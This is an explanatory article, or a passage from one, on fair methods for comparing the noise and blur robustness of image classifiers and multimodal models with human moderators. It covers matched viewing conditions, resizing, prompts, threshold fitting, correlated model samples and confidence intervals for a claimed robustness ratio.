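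The human peak also varies with the brightness and other properties of the pattern. The contrast study puts it at 4 to 6 cycles per degree, and Cai and colleagues put it at 2 to 4. The invented model could therefore match one human curve but not the other. Changing the assumption only shifts the model's curve along the frequency axis, but that shift changes its correlation with the human curve. Both studies took the human curve from an existing model of human vision instead of having people view the studies' own patterns, so there is no recorded viewing distance to check the assumption against.

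Giving people and models the same damaged files avoids much of this problem. In Chen's blur experiment, four people and 14 models named the objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. The blur thresholds of four models matched the human threshold, and no model tolerated more blur than people did. Chen assumed that each photograph covered 3 degrees of the visual field, but needed this only to convert blur into eyesight on a letter chart, not to compare the thresholds. The human threshold still depends on how large the photographs actually looked, so a tester should record the screen size and viewing distance.

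Even identical files can reach the two observers in different forms. Many classifiers shrink a picture to a fixed size before analysing it. Suppose the software reduces a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 448 by 448 by averaging each block of four. If the noise in each pixel is independent, its standard deviation after averaging is

σ / √4 = σ / 2

so noise of 40 in the file reaches the network as noise of 20. If people looked at small pictures with the noise added after shrinking, the classifier could appear to tolerate twice as much noise without being any better at seeing through it. The tester should save the picture that actually enters the network and measure the noise there as well as in the original file.

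### Time, answers, practice and instructions

Exposure time has no direct equivalent in a network that processes each picture in a single pass. Funke and colleagues suggest choosing it according to the human ability under study, such as what people recognise within a certain time after the picture appears. Chen's reference group saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, while the people in the LAION-C experiment had 2.5 seconds. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) predicts that people without enough time to search a display would perform more like current models, but it collected no new human data to test this. Measuring people at a short and a long exposure would show whether how a classifier compares with them depends on the time allowed.

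The human and the machine must also be allowed the same answers. Suppose each can correctly judge 40% of a set of noisy posts and cannot judge the rest. If an observer has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it will guess about half of the remaining 60% correctly and score about 70%. If it can answer "can't tell" for those posts and the tester counts that as an error, it will score 40%. Both should also see the same number of posts per trial, because choosing between two posts is easier than judging one.

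Practice can give either people or networks an advantage. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of noise can beat people on it, but a volunteer may never have seen that noise before. To compare how well people and machines cope with unfamiliar damage, a tester has to keep the noise out of the network's training. If the aim is to compare experienced observers, the tester should give people practice trials with feedback. A classifier whose training data is undisclosed can be used only in the second kind of comparison.

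People and models should get the same policy, definitions and examples. Giving both the same text isn't enough, since people can ask what a question means and models may respond to small changes in wording. Testing several versions of the instructions, chosen beforehand, would show how much the threshold depends on phrasing. Trying 25 prompts on the test posts and reporting only the best result would give the model an advantage over people who had one set of instructions.

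### The same point on the same kind of curve

Two thresholds are comparable only if they mark the same level of performance, which isn't always the same percentage correct. Chen allowed for lapses by setting the threshold halfway between chance and each observer's score on clean photographs. With 16 possible answers, the threshold is 52% correct for an observer whose clean score is 98% and 46% for one whose clean score is 86%.

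Human and model thresholds should also be estimated in the same way. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* compares a model with people from an earlier experiment by Harrison and colleagues, in which participants chose which of two scatterplots showed the stronger correlation. The published human thresholds came from a rule for deciding when a series of trials had converged, while the model's came from the 75%-correct point on a Weibull curve. The paper therefore fits the same curve to the participants' individual answers and uses the same 75% point.

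After refitting, the human thresholds remained consistent with the published ones, and the model's thresholds were inside or right next to the human 95% confidence intervals at all six correlation strengths. The agreement was therefore not due to the estimation rule. Refitting was possible only because the answers to individual trials were available. The model was a simple classifier that used about 1,000 statistics of each image, so the result is a precedent for the method but doesn't directly apply to multimodal models.

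Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two observers are equal, because a small or noisy experiment may miss a large difference. Chen divided each model's loss of accuracy under blur by the human loss, and counted the two as equal only if the ratio's 90% confidence interval lay between 0.80 and 1.25. Seven of the 14 models met this standard after a correction for multiple tests. The standard is sensible, but four people are too few to show reliably how much human observers vary.

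### Samples of people and of machines

If one model answers the same question 20 times, the answers come from one observer, not 20. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that answers from separate conversations may be independent draws from the model's output, but they all come from the same trained network. Treating them as if they came from different participants makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

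The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose a model judges 100 posts 20 times each, and repeated answers to the same post have a correlation of 0.9. The 2,000 answers are worth

2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.9) = 110

independent ones. At 75% accuracy the standard error is then 4.1 percentage points, while a formula that counts every answer gives 1.0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around independent units, such as separate prompt conditions, instead of the total number of answers. For a robustness test, the most important unit is usually the post.

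The scatterplot study simulated 100 "virtual participants" by having the same trained classifier judge different sets of charts, so the spread in their results measures variation between those sets. The model closely matched the average person but, as the researchers acknowledge, it didn't match the variation between people.

Giving a model different personas doesn't solve the problem. Chen also used data from SURE, an earlier study in which viewers chose between two ways of breaking subtitles into lines. Some viewers chose the break that kept phrases together in 23% of trials, and others chose it every time. Chen gave three recent models a persona for each viewer that included facts such as the viewer's age, language and hearing. The personas' choices varied 8 to 20 times less than the viewers' did for two of the models, and didn't vary at all for the third.

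Testing one classifier is enough for a claim about that classifier alone, but a claim about machines in general needs many models. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) warns that even these are not fully independent. Developers often train different models on overlapping data, so ten models may add much less information than ten unrelated observers would.

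The choice of human reference can change whether a classifier appears more or less robust than humans. Suppose five moderators have noise thresholds of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 brightness levels, and a classifier has a threshold of 40. The classifier tolerates 1.7 times as much noise as the moderators' average of 24 and twice as much as the median moderator, but less than the best moderator.

Luck also inflates the best score. If ten moderators are all truly 80% accurate and each judges 100 posts, the highest of their ten scores will average about 86%. A tester can avoid this by picking the best moderator on one set of posts and measuring that person on another. The same applies when picking the best of several models. Firestone warns about a related bias, where researchers imagine people at their best and compare them with machines in poor conditions.

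*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, has rules that would also suit screening tests. Under the standard, a report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the test conditions. If it summarizes the human results with something other than the mean or the measure used for the model, it must include a reason for that choice.

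### When the conditions should differ

An operator choosing between a classifier and a team of moderators needs to know how each performs under its normal working conditions, which a fully matched comparison may not show. Limiting the moderators to 200 milliseconds is of little use if at work they could zoom in, read the surrounding posts or ask a colleague. The classifier should keep its own resizing software, prompt and decision threshold, even if it works from a smaller picture than the moderators do, because that is part of what the operator would be choosing.

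Firestone separates his question, whether people and machines process information in similar ways, from the engineering goal of building a useful machine. Funke and colleagues also want the conditions for people and machines to be as similar as possible, because they are investigating mechanisms. Their advice doesn't require an operator to handicap either system.

A practical comparison should use a fair sample of the posts the operator receives, with the damage that really occurs. The correct labels should come from the undamaged originals and a written policy. If other moderators set the labels from the damaged versions, people will score well partly because they make the same mistakes as the labelers. The test should count misses and false alarms separately, and include any combined system under consideration, such as a classifier that sends doubtful posts to a moderator.

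Showing that people and a model share a mechanism requires matched inputs and tasks, and tests that distinguish between possible explanations. Chen gives an example from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which small fins at the ends of a line change its apparent length. The average effect on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general multimodal model, was 99% of the effect on people. But only outward fins misled the model, whereas fins in either direction mislead people. When Chen moved the fins 24 pixels away from the line, 82% of the model's effect disappeared. The model was apparently counting part of the fins as part of the line, so its similar average effect had a different cause from the effect in people.

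### A claim about noise and human moderators

Suppose a company announces that "the classifier tolerates twice as much noise as a human moderator", based on a threshold of 40 for the classifier and 20 for one moderator. Resizing or the choice of moderator could alone explain the difference. The following evidence would make the claim much stronger.

| Condition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Unit | Noise as a standard deviation in brightness levels, measured in the original file and again after resizing |
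| Viewing | The same noisy files for both, with the moderators' screen, viewing distance and use of zoom on record |
| Task | The same posts, policy and permitted answers, with one post per trial |
| Time and practice | A stated time limit, and a description of the moderators' experience and the classifier's training with noise |
| Threshold | The noise at which d' falls to the same value for both, from the same type of fitted curve, with d' on clean posts |
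| Observers | Several moderators, and a choice of mean, median or best made before the test |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for the ratio of the two thresholds, based on resampling both posts and moderators |

Using d' keeps response bias out of the comparison, and d' on clean posts shows which observer is better without noise.

Suppose the company runs this test and the ratio of the thresholds is again 2. Ratios are easier to analyse as logarithms, and ln 2 is 0.69. If the standard error on that scale is 0.13, the 95% confidence interval runs from

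e^(0.69 − 1.96 × 0.13) = 1.5 to e^(0.69 + 1.96 × 0.13) = 2.6

This is good evidence that the classifier tolerates more noise than the moderators, but not that it tolerates at least twice as much, which would require the lower end to be 2 or more. "About twice" is easier to defend because the 90% interval, from 1.62 to 2.48, just fits inside the range of 1.6 to 2.5 that Chen's margins permit for a claimed ratio of 2.

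An operator who wants to replace moderators with the classifier would still need to know how often it misses violations and raises false alarms on real traffic, at the decision threshold the operator will use. If few uploads have noise above 20, the classifier's advantage at 40 hardly matters. A researcher who wants to claim that the classifier has better vision would need to repeat the test with the resizing matched and with kinds of noise the classifier wasn't trained on.
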